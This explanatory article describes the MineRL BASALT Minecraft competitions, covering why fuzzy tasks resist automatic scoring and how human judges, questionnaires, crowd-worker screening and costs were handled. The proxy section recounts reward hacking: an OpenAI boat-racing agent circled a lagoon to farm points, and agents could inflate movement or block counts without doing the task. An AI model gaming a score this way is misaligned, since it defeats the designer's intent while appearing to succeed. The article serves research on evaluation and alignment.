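# Human judgment as the score for open-ended game tasks

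## Why some game tasks have no automatic score

Researchers who train computer programs to play video games usually let a piece of code keep the score. The code reads the state of the game and returns a number, and the number shows which program plays better. Some tasks resist this treatment. A player who builds a house to suit the village around it has done the job well or badly, and anyone who knows the game can see which, but nobody has managed to write the difference down as a formula. For tasks like this, researchers have asked people to supply the score. A judge watches recordings of two programs attempting the same task and picks the better one, and a rating system turns many such choices into a ranking. The MineRL BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 worked this way, in the game Minecraft. (BASALT stands for Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks; MineRL is a project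 that adapts Minecraft for research on machine learning.)

Minecraft has no fixed goal. Players dig up the cubic blocks that make up the landscape, place them elsewhere, and combine them into tools and furniture, which is called crafting. The landscape divides into biomes, which are regions such as plains, desert or steep hills, and has occasional villages with houses, farms, paths and villagers. The game generates each world from a single number, the seed. Two players who start from the same seed get the same hills and the same village, so any difference in their results comes from how they played.

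An agent here is a program that plays the game by itself. At each step in the 2022 competition, the agent received an image of the screen, roughly what a human player sees, and sent back key presses and mouse movements. There were twenty steps per second of game time. One attempt at a task is an episode, which begins when the agent appears in the world ("spawns") and ends when the agent signals that it has finished, dies or runs out of time. A three-minute limit allows 3,600 steps.

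### A task that code can score

Many game-playing agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries things, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to receive more. The reward function is the rule that determines these rewards. It is one use of a programmatic score, which is any score that code computes from the state of the game without human judgment.

Obtaining a diamond shovel is easy to score automatically. The player must cut wood, make a crude pickaxe, use it to mine stone, make a better pickaxe, and so on through iron to diamond. MineRL's documentation lists the reward for each item: 1 point for a log, 2 for planks, 8 for a wooden pickaxe, 16 for cobblestone, 64 for iron ore, 256 for an iron pickaxe, 1,024 for a diamond and 2,048 for the shovel, with a few smaller steps in between. An agent that collects each reward once earns 547 points if it stops at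 the iron pickaxe and 3,619 if it makes the shovel. The code only has to check what the agent is carrying, and people would not disagree about whether it holds a diamond shovel.

The task is still hard. Attempts are limited to 18,000 steps, or fifteen minutes, and one of the strongest models that entrants could build on in 2022 found diamonds in only 20% of its attempts. How hard a task is to perform is separate from how hard it is to score, and people finish one of the BASALT tasks in about a minute.

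### The four BASALT tasks

*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), an account of the second competition, reprints the instructions that entrants saw. MineRL's documentation lists the exact starting items.

| Task | Instruction, in brief | Start and items | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Look for a cave and end the episode inside it. No digging down from the surface. | Plains; no items | 3 minutes |
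| MakeWaterfall | Build a beautiful waterfall, move to a good viewpoint and "take a scenic picture" of it. | Steep hills; a water bucket, 20 cobblestone, a stone pickaxe and a stone shovel | 5 minutes |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Next to a village house, build a pen with a gate and at least two animals of one kind, and no other kind. Do not harm the village. | Village; 64 fences, 64 gates, and one each of carrot, wheat and wheat seeds to lure animals | 5 minutes |
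| BuildVillageHouse | Build a new house in the style of the village, in an appropriate place, without harming the village. Then turn slowly to show the walls and roof. | Village; 64 each of 28 materials, a stone axe and a stone pickaxe | 12 minutes |

The agent ends an episode by pressing the Escape key. Minecraft has no camera, so for the waterfall the view at that moment counts as the photograph. (In 2021 the agent threw a snowball to take its picture.)

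Researchers call these tasks fuzzy because people can tell whether they were done well, but nobody can fully capture that judgment in a programmatic score. With full access to the game world, code could count the animals inside a fence and check for a gate, which covers a good part of the pen task. It could also detect water flowing down a hillside, but could not so easily tell whether the waterfall is beautiful. In 2022, judges found that the winning team's agent made waterfalls at a rate close to that of the human experts, but did much worse on the choice of site and on the picture. A score based only on whether a waterfall existed would have rated that agent nearly as high as the experts.

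### Trying to write a score for a village house

BuildVillageHouse is the hardest task to score automatically. To see why, suppose the programmer could read every block in the world before and after the episode, which is far more access than the competition gave its entrants.

The obvious automatic score, a count of the blocks the agent has placed, can favor the worse build. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), the paper that released the competition's data, reports that people who do the task click the right mouse button, which places a block, around 180 times per attempt. If the code required at least 100 new blocks, a heap of 100 dirt blocks would pass and a neat cottage of 90 would fail.

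To look for walls, the code can start from a point inside the structure and check that no path through empty space leads outside. A sealed cube of dirt passes this test although nobody could enter it, while a pleasant house with an open doorway fails. If the programmer then requires exactly one opening, the cube passes once it has a hole in one side, and a house with both a front and a back door fails.

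Materials look more promising, since each type of village uses its own, and MineRL's documentation points entrants to a published list. The code can require that most of the new blocks appear on the list for that village. But in a village of oak houses, an oak box with a hole in it would pass. The neighbouring houses also look alike because of the pitch of their roofs, the posts at their corners and the placing of their windows. Comparing the new house block by block with the existing ones would catch the box, but it would also penalise the variation the instructions ask for, since the organisers wrote that they were "more interested in having slight deviations" than in exact copies. The code would still have to determine how much deviation is slight and which kinds keep the style.

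Code can compare the village before and after the build, but the comparison does not reliably detect damage. The instructions let the builder reshape the ground to make room, so a changed block may be harmless. A house built flush against a neighbour's front door harms the village without changing any of its blocks. The organisers defined harm only by examples, including attacking villagers and taking animals from existing pens.

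Automatic checks can also go wrong on the two remaining conditions, the site and the tour. A house built in the middle of the village path would pass a limit on its distance from the path. If the tour check only requires the agent to turn full circle, an agent could pass while standing right up against a wall.

Code that checks all the conditions together accepts an oak box with a hole, standing in the roadway, and rejects a cottage with a back door on a levelled plot. A programmer can fix each of these errors, but every fix begins with somebody looking at a house and deciding that the code got it wrong. The standard is therefore that person's judgment, which the code only approximates. In the BEDD paper, Milani and colleagues make the general point that a designer who specifies a goal in code must list in advance every outcome and constraint that matters, which designers cannot do in practice.

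### Proxies and how agents exploit them

A rough automatic score may still be useful because it can catch some failures without a human judge. An agent that never places a block has not built a house, and one that never moves has probably not found a cave. The BEDD paper proposes proxy measures of this sort, using right-clicks to approximate blocks placed and movement key presses to approximate distance travelled. Episode length can also help. Human players took about 6.5 minutes on average to build the house, 2 minutes for the pen and 1 minute for the cave, so an agent that finishes far from the usual time may be doing something wrong.

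These numbers are useful for monitoring training, but they become unreliable when someone trains an agent to raise them because, according to the paper, they "can be easily exploited". For example, an agent can add to its movement total without travelling by holding down the forward key while pressed against a cliff, and it can match a human builder's block count by dropping 180 blocks in a line across a field.

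A proxy for success can be wrong even when no one is trying to game it. The BEDD paper counts an episode by one of its paid human players as a success if the player ended it deliberately, rather than dying or running out of time. By that rule, players succeeded in 92 to 98% of episodes, depending on the task. Yet in 67 cave episodes the player found a cave, then went off to explore instead of pressing Escape to end the episode. In one waterfall episode the player finished the waterfall and then stared at it until time ran out. The rule counts these as failures. It counts as a success a cave episode that lasted under two seconds, which the researchers attribute to a misclick. Episode length would not reliably separate real successes from false ones either, because another player found a cave and ended the episode in under three seconds. Such cases are rare, well under 1% of the data by the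 researchers' estimate, but these players were paid to do the task properly. Training an agent on the rule would push it towards whatever the rule rewards, whether or not that meant doing the task.

The older example of that drift, which the BASALT organisers cite in both the proposal and the report for their first competition, comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by the AI laboratory OpenAI. OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but none directly for progress round it. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could keep circling and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% higher than human players. The game's built-in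 score had looked reasonable to people who knew the subject well, and a score devised for village houses would have many more gaps for an agent to exploit.

### What the organisers wanted to test

*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021), the proposal for the first competition, attributes the problem to training that treats a reward function as a complete and correct description of what the designer wants in every possible situation. The function is really one piece of evidence about what the designer wants, and it may be mistaken. The organisers therefore wanted to encourage methods that let people convey their intentions in other ways, such as demonstrating the task, comparing two attempts, or correcting an attempt as it unfolds. These methods are called learning from human feedback.

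They also chose an open-ended game because researchers had mostly tested such methods on games and simulations built for reinforcement learning, where the environment reveals the goal. In many Atari games, a player who does the wrong thing dies or gets stuck, so an agent that seeks only novelty and never sees a score still scores well. On Hopper, a simulated robot that has to stay upright, an agent given a constant reward whatever it did reached about a third of expert performance, because agents that survive longer tend to score higher. Minecraft reveals much less about the goal, since a player could reasonably be doing almost anything.

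The tasks therefore had no reward function. AIcrowd, which hosted the competition, told entrants that this was deliberate and meant to mimic real tasks, which people can often describe but seldom formalise. Entrants could not make up for the missing reward by reading the game's internal records, such as the type of every nearby block. The proposal rules out even a training signal that detects whether the agent is in a village, because the real world has no such records. Almost any other method was allowed, including hand-written scripts. The drawback is that the judges see only what an agent does, and the 2022 winner built its houses with hand-written routines. To reward entries closer to the competition's purpose, the organisers gave separate prizes that year for research contributions.

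Shah and colleagues also hoped the methods would have wider uses. A law cannot simply require an AI system to be "fair" while nobody can define fairness in code, but it could require developers to train the system on what a reasonable person would call fair. The same methods might also help to keep powerful systems working towards goals that people hold. The competition tested whether the methods could get a house built, not whether they would work for these wider uses.

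### From the first competition to a public dataset

The first competition, part of the NeurIPS machine learning conference, opened in July 2021 and took submissions until October. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports around 300 registered participants and 271 submissions, with ten teams entering agents for all four tasks. (The later account of the 2022 competition gives 358 individuals in 37 teams for 2021.) MineRL Diamond, a sister competition whose tasks had reward functions, drew around 450 participants and 1,190 submissions. The organisers suspected that the lack of a score was part of the reason for the difference. Without one, entrants could hardly tell whether a change had improved their agent, and the public leaderboard had too few human comparisons to help. The organisers had meant FindCave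 to be the easiest task and BuildVillageHouse the hardest. All the submissions did about equally badly on BuildVillageHouse, and even on FindCave the best agents did far worse than people.

For 2022 the organisers kept the four tasks. According to AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022*, entrants could now start from models already trained on Minecraft, and agents had to craft as people do, by opening the inventory and using the mouse. The organisers also added an introductory track, the diamond shovel, which code could score, so that newcomers could learn the system. Participation rose to 446 individuals in 63 teams, with 504 submissions. The organisers credit the introductory track with part of the increase, and think that much of the rest came from less experienced teams, since the better scores had hardly changed.

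The BEDD dataset followed in 2023, after two competitions in which no agent had matched the human players. It contains 13,928 videos of people doing the four tasks, totalling 361 hours, although the 2022 account reports more than 600 hours of demonstrations. It also contains 3,049 comparisons in which a judge chose between two recorded attempts or called a draw. Along with the data, the researchers published rules for using the tasks as a standing benchmark. Agents may see only the screen image and must play on a fixed list of seeds the organisers reserved for testing. The researchers encourage automated evaluation for quick feedback during development, but the final evaluation must use human judges.

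## What judges watch and what they are asked

In 2022, judges did all their work on one web page, which showed two recordings of the same task side by side with a questionnaire underneath. The organisers built their ranking from about 3,000 completed questionnaires.

### One match, step by step

Before the judging, the organisers ran every agent on a fixed list of seeds for each task and recorded the episodes. Entrants did not train on these seeds. In their account of the competition, Milani and colleagues report ten evaluation seeds, while the BEDD paper lists eleven per task. Minecraft sometimes starts the player in a snowy village without animals, so for the pen task the organisers promised to use only villages with suitable animals nearby. Because the BEDD paper prints the seeds, keeping them out of training is now up to whoever uses the benchmark.

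A match began when a judge accepted a job on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and followed a link to AIcrowd's site. According to the BEDD paper by Milani and colleagues, the site's software picked one of the four tasks at random. It then chose two agents, favouring the pair whose comparison would most reduce uncertainty in the ratings, and loaded a recording of each from the same seed.

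Judges saw the agents labeled only as "Left Player" and "Right Player". A description of the task was above the videos, and judges could also watch example videos of good attempts, with explanations of why they were good. The instructions said that judges' answers would be used to rank the competition's entries, but did not mention that some recordings showed people playing.

The judge then worked down the questionnaire. These are the questions for two of the tasks, slightly shortened:

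| Part of the form | MakeWaterfall | BuildVillageHouse |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions, with a box to tick for each player | Did this player create a waterfall? Did the video end with the player looking at a waterfall that the player had built? | Did the player harm the village, for example by taking penned animals, damaging houses or farms, or attacking villagers? |
| Comparative questions, answered left, draw, right or not applicable | Who moved more efficiently? Who chose the better location? Who took the better "picture"? Who seemed more human-like? | Who chose the better location? Whose structure was most like a house? Who was better at removing unnecessary blocks, or at never placing them? Who made better use of the block types in the village's other houses? Whose house better matched the village's style? Whose house looked better? Who seemed more human-like? |
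| Overall choice, answered left, right or draw | Which player is better overall? | Which player is better overall? |
| Justification | At least 100 characters | At least 100 characters |

Only the overall choice and the justification had an asterisk, which usually marks a required answer. The pen task had the longest list of direct questions, six in all, including whether animals could escape from the pen and whether it had a proper gate.

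The house form has no question about the tour that the instructions require, and no direct question about whether the player built a house. If both players placed a few stray blocks and stopped, the judge could answer "draw" or "not applicable" to every question, and the justification would be the only record that neither had built a house. The judges' version of the task also left out the organisers' remark that they preferred slight deviations to an exact copy. Each judge therefore had to decide whether a near-copy of the house next door matched the village's style better than a looser variation.

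### What each design choice does

Using the same seed for both videos removes much of the luck from a match. Otherwise, one agent might start twenty steps from a cave and the other on an empty plain, and the first would probably finish sooner even if it searched badly. A shared start also makes judging easier. When two agents build in the same village, the judge has to learn only one local style. If a farm is intact in the left player's video but has a hole in its fence in the right player's, the judge has good reason to suspect damage. Some luck remains because an agent may suit one landscape better than others, so a ranking needs matches on several seeds.

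Allowing draws means judges don't have to choose arbitrarily between two recordings that are equally good or equally bad. In 2022 judges called a draw in 28% of cave comparisons and 44% of pen comparisons. Milani and colleagues read the higher rates on the pen and house tasks as a sign that the entries there were harder to tell apart. But a judge with a slight preference can also answer "draw", and the answer then doesn't record that preference. On the waterfall form, judges were also supposed to answer "draw" on location if neither player had made a waterfall. A draw on that question can therefore mean two equally good sites or no waterfalls, and a reader needs the direct questions to know which.

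Judges answer the specific questions before the overall one so that they have looked at the requirements before choosing. The instructions described the specific questions as ones that "may help you decide". The answers also give the organisers some explanation of a low score. In the proposal for the first competition, Shah and colleagues planned extra questions because they worried that a human verdict can be opaque. They expected the questions to help only partly, since a judge may respond to a feature that nobody thought to ask about.

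Asking about details first may also influence the verdict. Every form asked about human-likeness immediately before the overall choice, although none of the task instructions calls for human-like play. A judge who has just decided that the left player moves like a person may carry that impression into the overall choice. The questions always came in the same order, so the data cannot show how often this happened.

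The compulsory justification makes careless work harder. A judge could answer the other questions at random, but the justification must be at least 100 characters, or nearly twenty words, about the two videos, and the organisers could read it and discard answers that made no sense. Judges usually wrote about twice the minimum, with averages of 198 to 218 characters depending on the task. Justifications were shortest for the pen task, and Milani and colleagues suggest that its many specific questions had already covered much of what judges wanted to explain. Justifications can also supply facts that no question covers. In one cave comparison, the judge noted that the left player "went AFK" (away from the keyboard), meaning the player had stopped playing.

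### The last frame as a photograph

The last frame of a waterfall video served as the photograph, so the judge did not need a separate image. In 2021, agents took the picture by using a snowball, which also ended the episode. AIcrowd told entrants that every agent would carry a snowball, whatever its task.

In 2022, after the switch to the Escape key, the judges' page still described taking the picture by throwing a snowball, which was no longer among the starting items. A judge who took this literally could have concluded that neither player had taken a picture, in which case the form called for a draw on picture quality. The direct question about the end of the video avoided this problem because the judge only had to check what the player was looking at.

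That question specifies a waterfall built by the player because a steep landscape can have natural ones. Shah and colleagues observed that the 2021 behavioural cloning baseline had learned to walk up to waterfalls but did not typically make any. A still image from such an episode might look excellent, so judges can tell only from the recording whether the agent poured the water.

In the cave task, entrants had to end the episode inside the cave, and judges compared how well the two players realised they had found one. An agent that walks into a cave and out again has shown that it can reach caves, but not that it can recognise them. But the video does not directly show why the episode ended. The paid player who stared at a finished waterfall until time ran out failed by the BEDD rule, yet a judge would have to agree that the video ended on a waterfall the player had built.

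### What a video hides

The recording shows only what the player sees. The house task partly addresses this by requiring a tour, which brings the walls and roof into view. The pen task requires no tour, although judges must say whether the animals could escape. They have to judge the fence from what the player saw while building it, so they may never see a gap on the far side or an animal that slips out through an open gate while the player is looking elsewhere.

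Judges can also see more than the agent did. In 2021 they watched videos at ordinary resolution, while agents typically received a much coarser version of the same view. AIcrowd said the higher resolution was meant to keep judges from having to squint. A cave mouth that a judge easily sees might have been only a few dark pixels to the agent, so the judge may think the agent ignored something it had little chance of detecting.

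Long episodes make it harder for judges to watch everything. Two house recordings of average human length would take 13 minutes to watch one after the other, but in the BEDD timings judges spent an average of 6.3 minutes on a house comparison, including the questionnaire and the justification. A house episode can last four times as long as a cave episode, but house comparisons took only about a quarter longer than cave comparisons, which averaged 5.0 minutes.

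Part of the explanation may be that some agents finished early, or that judges played both videos at once. Even so, the figures suggest that many judges did not watch long recordings from beginning to end at normal speed. The spread of individual times was almost as large as the average. Skipping to the end is a reasonable way to compare two finished houses, but not to judge harm to the village. A judge who skips ahead will see the tour but may miss the builder breaking a neighbour's wall several minutes earlier.

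### The reference agents

Four of the agents that judges compared in 2022 were not competing for prizes. Two were expert human players, who also co-wrote the BEDD paper and recorded themselves doing the same tasks on the same evaluation seeds as the other agents. The third pressed keys and moved the mouse at random. The fourth was the behavioural cloning baseline, which the organisers had given to entrants as a starting point. They had built it by taking VPT (Video PreTraining), an OpenAI model that learned to play Minecraft largely from online videos, and training it further to copy recorded human attempts at each task.

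Ratings built from comparisons need such fixed points because they only measure an agent relative to the others in the group. After the first competition, Shah and colleagues acknowledged that the scores had no meaning outside that group, which made it hard to compare one year with the next. Their leaderboard included the baseline but no human players, so readers could not tell how close the winning team came to doing the task as well as a person.

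The 2022 organisers used the human experts and the random agent as upper and lower bounds on performance. The baseline shows whether a team improved on the agent the organisers supplied. The random agent is also a check on the judges. Milani and colleagues advise researchers to confirm that it scores poorly on every question except harm to the village, where it may score well because it does no damage. If it did well on style or location, the judging would probably be at fault.

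The upper bound is less certain because it rests on only two people. Both had helped run the competition and knew what the organisers meant by a good house, so an ordinary Minecraft player given only the written task might do less well. The gap between these experts and the best agent may therefore overstate the gap between ordinary players and that agent.

### The 2021 procedure and the quick grade

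In 2021, too, a contractor judged each match by choosing between videos of two agents doing the same task on the same seed. The planned 2021 procedure also included a calibration phase, in which judges would first see examples with an indication of how good each one was. In 2022, judges could consult example videos if they wished. Human-likeness was also handled differently in 2021, when it had its own prize and judges compared agents on it separately from the main ranking, so it could not influence their verdict on the task.

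Draws made up 80% of answers in the first year and 28% to 44% in 2022, depending on the task. Agents had improved in the meantime, but Milani and colleagues caution that the change from contractors to Mechanical Turk workers may account for the difference. Comparing the two years therefore does not show whether the new questionnaire helped judges choose.

The bigger change was to the public leaderboard, which entrants followed while the competition was open. In 2021 it also used pairwise comparisons, but these came from site visitors and from entrants, whom the organisers encouraged with a $500 lottery. Paid contractors supplied the comparisons for the final round, and entrants could not take part, partly to prevent sabotage. Shah and colleagues report that the public leaderboard, which had too few comparisons, ended up in a completely different order from the final one. They recommended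 that future organisers either make it accurate or remove it.

For 2022 the organisers replaced it with a quick grade. Under AIcrowd's *Challenge Rules*, an organiser watched one recording of an agent per task and marked it from 1 to 5, and the leaderboard showed the average over the four tasks. A 1 meant the agent performed like the random agent, a 2 like the baseline and a 5 like a human player. The rules didn't define 3 and 4, so organisers had to use their own judgment to grade agents that fell between the baseline and a human. With only one recording, an easy seed could also raise a team's mark. The organisers wanted only a rough ordering while submissions were open, and they excluded the grades from the final evaluation.

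### Comparing or grading

Grading takes less work than comparison, since a judge watches one video and produces a usable number. In the BEDD paper, Milani and colleagues give two reasons for comparing instead. The BASALT tasks are so hard that many attempts are partial successes, and it is unclear how to grade a partial success on its own. It is also difficult to ensure that grades mean the same thing for different agents.

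If a pen has a gate and sound fences but only one of the two required animals, one judge might give it 4 out of 5 because most of the work is there, and another might give it 2 because the task is unfinished. If a second recording shows an agent that never put down a fence, both judges will prefer the pen, and they do not have to agree on what a 4 means. Comparison can also separate two complete failures that might both receive the lowest grade. In one waterfall justification that the BEDD paper reprints, the judge wrote that the left player could not climb the mountainside. The right player had not finished the task either, but at least seemed able to find its way around.

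This advantage shrinks when agents fail in different ways. If one player builds a tidy pen with no animals and the other lures two cows to a spot without a fence, the judge has to decide which half of the task matters more, just as a grader would. A comparison also takes two videos to produce one answer, and it doesn't show whether the winner did the task well. The BASALT questionnaire partly makes up for this by adding a few pass-or-fail questions, such as "did this player create a waterfall?", whose answers don't depend on the other player.

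How much the comparison itself helps is less clear. The researchers argue for their choice but don't test it by having judges both grade and compare the same recordings. The 2021 leaderboard does not settle the question either, since it used comparisons and still failed when there were too few of them.

### What the BEDD evaluation data contain

The organisers collected the answers between November 2022 and January 2023 and released them in BEDD. The dataset has 3,049 comparisons among 17 agents, 13 from the top 13 teams, plus the four reference agents. Each record includes the two agents' names, the videos the judge saw, the overall choice, the written justification, and the answers to the specific questions. The justifications total about 114,000 words.

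The paper also reports a total of 27,905 answers, which is the number of comparisons on each task multiplied by the number of questions on its form, counting the overall choice:

| Task | Comparisons | Questions on the form | Answers | Average judging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 722 | 9 | 6,498 | 5.0 minutes |
| MakeWaterfall | 682 | 7 | 4,774 | 4.9 minutes |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 914 | 11 | 10,054 | 5.3 minutes |
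| BuildVillageHouse | 731 | 9 | 6,579 | 6.3 minutes |
| Total | 3,049 | | 27,905 | 5.4 minutes |

The larger total overstates the dataset's size because a judge's nine answers about one pair of house videos all come from the same few minutes of watching. A judge who misses a broken wall may get several of them wrong. For ranking agents, the relevant number is the 3,049 comparisons. Seventeen agents form 136 possible pairs, so judges compared each pair about 22 times on average, or between five and six times per task.

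Researchers with a new agent can start from these data instead of paying for a full evaluation. They run the agent on the listed seeds, have judges compare its videos with the stored recordings, and add the results to the existing comparisons. The new agent then gets a rating on the same scale as the two experts and the random agent, provided the new judges choose much as the 2022 judges did.

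## Recruiting, checking and paying the judges

The 65 judges in 2022 were all Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. The 2021 judges were a much smaller group of hired contractors. Shah and colleagues thank eight people by first name for the comparisons that decided the 2021 winners, and report that a reasonably stable ranking took thousands of comparisons. If that means at least 2,000, and the eight did all the work, they averaged at least 250 each.

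Organisers can brief eight people together, answer their questions and notice when one of them has misread a task. But each person's taste then counts for about an eighth of the result. A larger pool reduces each person's influence, though a pool of 65 reduces it less than it would if everyone gave the same number of answers. According to Milani and colleagues, the busiest worker in 2022 supplied about 10% of the answers, which they describe as healthy diversity, and around ten workers gave more than 100 answers each. Those ten account for roughly a third or more of the 3,049 valid answers.

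The organisers could not interview these workers, so they required a long record of accepted work, set a quiz about Minecraft, and read the written justifications afterwards.

### The work record

Mechanical Turk called each paid job a HIT (human intelligence task), and the requester who posted it could approve or reject the finished work. Only workers with an acceptance rate of at least 99% and at least 10,000 completed HITs could even preview the BASALT job.

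This requirement keeps out new accounts and people whose work requesters often reject. It doesn't test knowledge of Minecraft, and it measures quality poorly because requesters approve nearly everything. Requesters on Amazon Mechanical Turk had 30 days to approve or reject a job, after which the platform approved it automatically, according to *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), the notice on the site since it closed permanently on 30 September 2026. Work that nobody had read therefore raised a worker's approval rate as much as work that a requester had checked and approved.

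Recent evidence from Prolific, a platform that recruits participants for academic studies, suggests that approval rates are a poor guide to chatbot use, and that a worker could use a chatbot often and still meet a 99% approval requirement. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 workers to 712,930 of their submissions. Researchers approved 99.6% of the submissions in which ChatGPT had helped and 99.7% of the others. They also paid for all 60 ChatGPT-assisted submissions where the study's instructions visibly banned AI and a payment decision was on record.

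### The quiz

Workers with a good enough record then took a test of basic Minecraft knowledge. In the BEDD paper, Milani and colleagues describe eight questions but print nine. Each question lists several statements or items, and the worker ticks the correct ones. The question on beds has one false statement, about furnaces, and three correct ones: a bed can speed up the night, it can change where the player reappears after dying, and making one requires an item that an animal drops. Other questions ask which creatures can hurt a player or what a player can eat. To pass, a worker had to get 65% of all the boxes right, and leaving a false statement blank counted as right.

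The scoring is generous in places, since ticking every box on the bed question would earn three out of four. But random guessing would usually fail. If the nine questions had four boxes each, a person tossing a coin for every box would get the 24 of 36 right needed to reach 65% only about 3% of the time.

The quiz probably kept out most people who knew nothing about the game and did not look up the answers. It could not keep out people who looked them up, and the BEDD paper now prints the correct answers. None of the questions concerns villages, building styles or scenery. Knowing that beef is edible, for example, does not show that a worker can judge whether a house suits its neighbours. The instructions also required at least five hours of play, but the paper describes no test of that experience other than the quiz.

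### Reading the justifications

After the judging, the organisers read the justifications and removed 417 of the 3,466 answers (12%) for low quality, leaving 3,049. They discarded duplicates, irrelevant text and the work of people who gave the same answer to every task. All the removed answers came from workers who had met the record requirement and passed the quiz. Milani and colleagues say the justifications helped substantially in finding bad answers, and they recommend the same arrangement for future competitions.

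Reading what workers write catches those who paste one sentence everywhere or write about something else. It is much less likely to catch a worker who skims both videos and writes something that would suit almost any match. For example, "The left player built a nicer house that fits the village, while the right player did not do very much" meets the 100-character minimum. To check whether it was true, an organiser would have to repeat the judge's work by watching both videos.

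### Text written by a chatbot

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, while the organisers were still collecting answers. From then on, a worker could paste the task description into it and ask for a few sentences in favour of the left player. The text would be relevant and worded differently each time, so checks for duplicates and irrelevant text would probably miss it. Nobody has measured how often this happened in the BASALT data. The available evidence comes from surveys, most of them conducted later.

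Suspected AI use among paid respondents can differ greatly between platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Mechanical Turk and Prolific in July and August 2025, admitting only people in the United States with approval rates above 98%. They flagged respondents who copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words, who pasted at least as many times as there were open-ended questions, or who admitted to using AI. They flagged 83.7% of 49 respondents on Mechanical Turk and 8% of 50 on Prolific. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of respondents also had closely related internet addresses, a possible sign of coordination.

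Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a chatbot, and their samples are small. They also required only 100 approved jobs on Mechanical Turk, a lower bar than BASALT's, and the pool of workers may have changed a great deal between 2022 and 2025. Their result is still strong evidence against relying on a work record. It also casts doubt on reading responses as a way to catch chatbot use. Two researchers judged by eye which responses a chatbot had written, and they took 11 of the 46 flagged respondents for genuine. Screening out unusually fast workers would not have helped either, since the flagged respondents took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes against six, although that difference was not statistically significant.

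Estimates of chatbot use on Prolific alone range from 1% to 45%, largely because researchers count different things. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a study with no protection against bots, in which 45% of participants showed at least one of two signs of possible chatbot use. Sehgal and colleagues, who could see workers' ChatGPT chats, found help from ChatGPT in 1.0% of submissions, although 68% of the workers had used it at least once. They could not see other chatbots, and their workers were all regular ChatGPT users, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

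*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers and found that 44 of 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers had seen answers they attributed to a chatbot. Most of the 44 judged by writing style, and six kept the answers and treated them like any others.

For the ranking, a worker's overall choice matters more than what the worker writes. If a worker watches both videos and chooses honestly but has a chatbot write the English, the comparison is still sound. It becomes unreliable when the worker picks a side at random without watching. If a fifth of the answers are random, an agent that should win 90% of its decisive matches wins 82% (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50). The order of the agents should stay the same, but the gaps between them shrink by a fifth, and separating two agents takes roughly 56% more comparisons.

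Checking the text cannot catch AI-assisted answers if the text is plausible. Sehgal and colleagues found that just over half of the assisted submissions included choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers, which Prolific's detector does not screen. They recommend tracking workers across studies, since 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Within a single study, an organiser could use BASALT's reference agents to count how often each worker prefers the random agent to an expert human. A chatbot-written justification would not hide a bad record. Recording keystrokes and pastes, as Xu and Malkin advise, would also help. Blocking paste worked less well in their test on Mechanical Turk, where 29.4% of the answers were then useless, such as a bare "yes" to an open question.

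### The bill

The organisers paid 3.75 dollars per answer, expecting each to take 15 minutes, which would have come to 15 dollars an hour. Milani and colleagues report that workers took 5.12 minutes on average and so earned 43.95 dollars an hour, though their timing table implies 5.4 minutes and about 42 dollars. The contractors who recorded the human demonstrations earned 20 dollars an hour for playing.

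The organisers spent 14,849.16 dollars on about 273 hours of judging, slightly more than the 14,000 dollars they offered in the three main prizes. That is about 4.87 dollars for each of the 3,049 valid comparisons, 30% more than they paid per answer. Discarded answers probably explain much of the difference. If the organisers paid for all 3,466 answers, those cost 12,997.50 dollars, which leaves about 1,850 for any fees and the bonuses they gave to workers who helped debug the form. The paper does not break down the total or put a price on the organisers' own time. Reading all the justifications would have taken 29 hours at half a minute each.

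Repeating the judging could cost much less. At 15 dollars an hour for the time judges actually took, each answer would cost about 1.34 dollars, close to the 1.25 dollars Xu and Malkin paid for their five-minute survey in 2025. Whether judges would watch as carefully for a third of the money is unknown. Paying per answer rewards speed whatever the amount, so a BASALT judge who finished in three minutes earned the equivalent of 75 dollars an hour.

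### What more agents and more certainty would cost

The estimates in this part are calculated from the 2022 totals. Each comparison involves two agents, so the 17 agents averaged 2 × 3,049 / 17, or about 359, comparisons each. Adding one agent with the same number of comparisons would cost 359 × $4.87, or about $1,750.

That buys only moderate precision. Near a win rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/n), where n is the number of decisive answers, meaning those that name a winner. For a margin of 5 percentage points, n must be 385. If 40% of answers are draws, 385 decisive answers take about 640 comparisons and cost about 3,100 dollars. The cost climbs steeply as the margin narrows:

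| Margin of error | Decisive answers | Comparisons, with 40% draws | Cost at 4.87 dollars each |
|---|---|---|---|
| ± 10 points | 97 | about 160 | about 800 dollars |
| ± 5 points | 385 | about 640 | about 3,100 dollars |
| ± 3 points | 1,068 | about 1,780 | about 8,700 dollars |
| ± 2 points | 2,401 | about 4,000 | about 19,500 dollars |

By the same formula, the 359 comparisons per agent in 2022 give a margin of error of about 7 points over all four tasks and about 13 points on any single task. Lopsided contests need fewer answers. For example, at a win rate of 90%, 139 decisive answers give a margin of 5 points.

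These margins are too narrow because they treat every answer as independent. The evaluation used only ten or eleven seeds per task, so hundreds of comparisons reuse the same few recordings. Adding judges gives a clearer picture of how people see those recordings, but finding out how the agent would do in a village it has not visited takes more seeds and videos.

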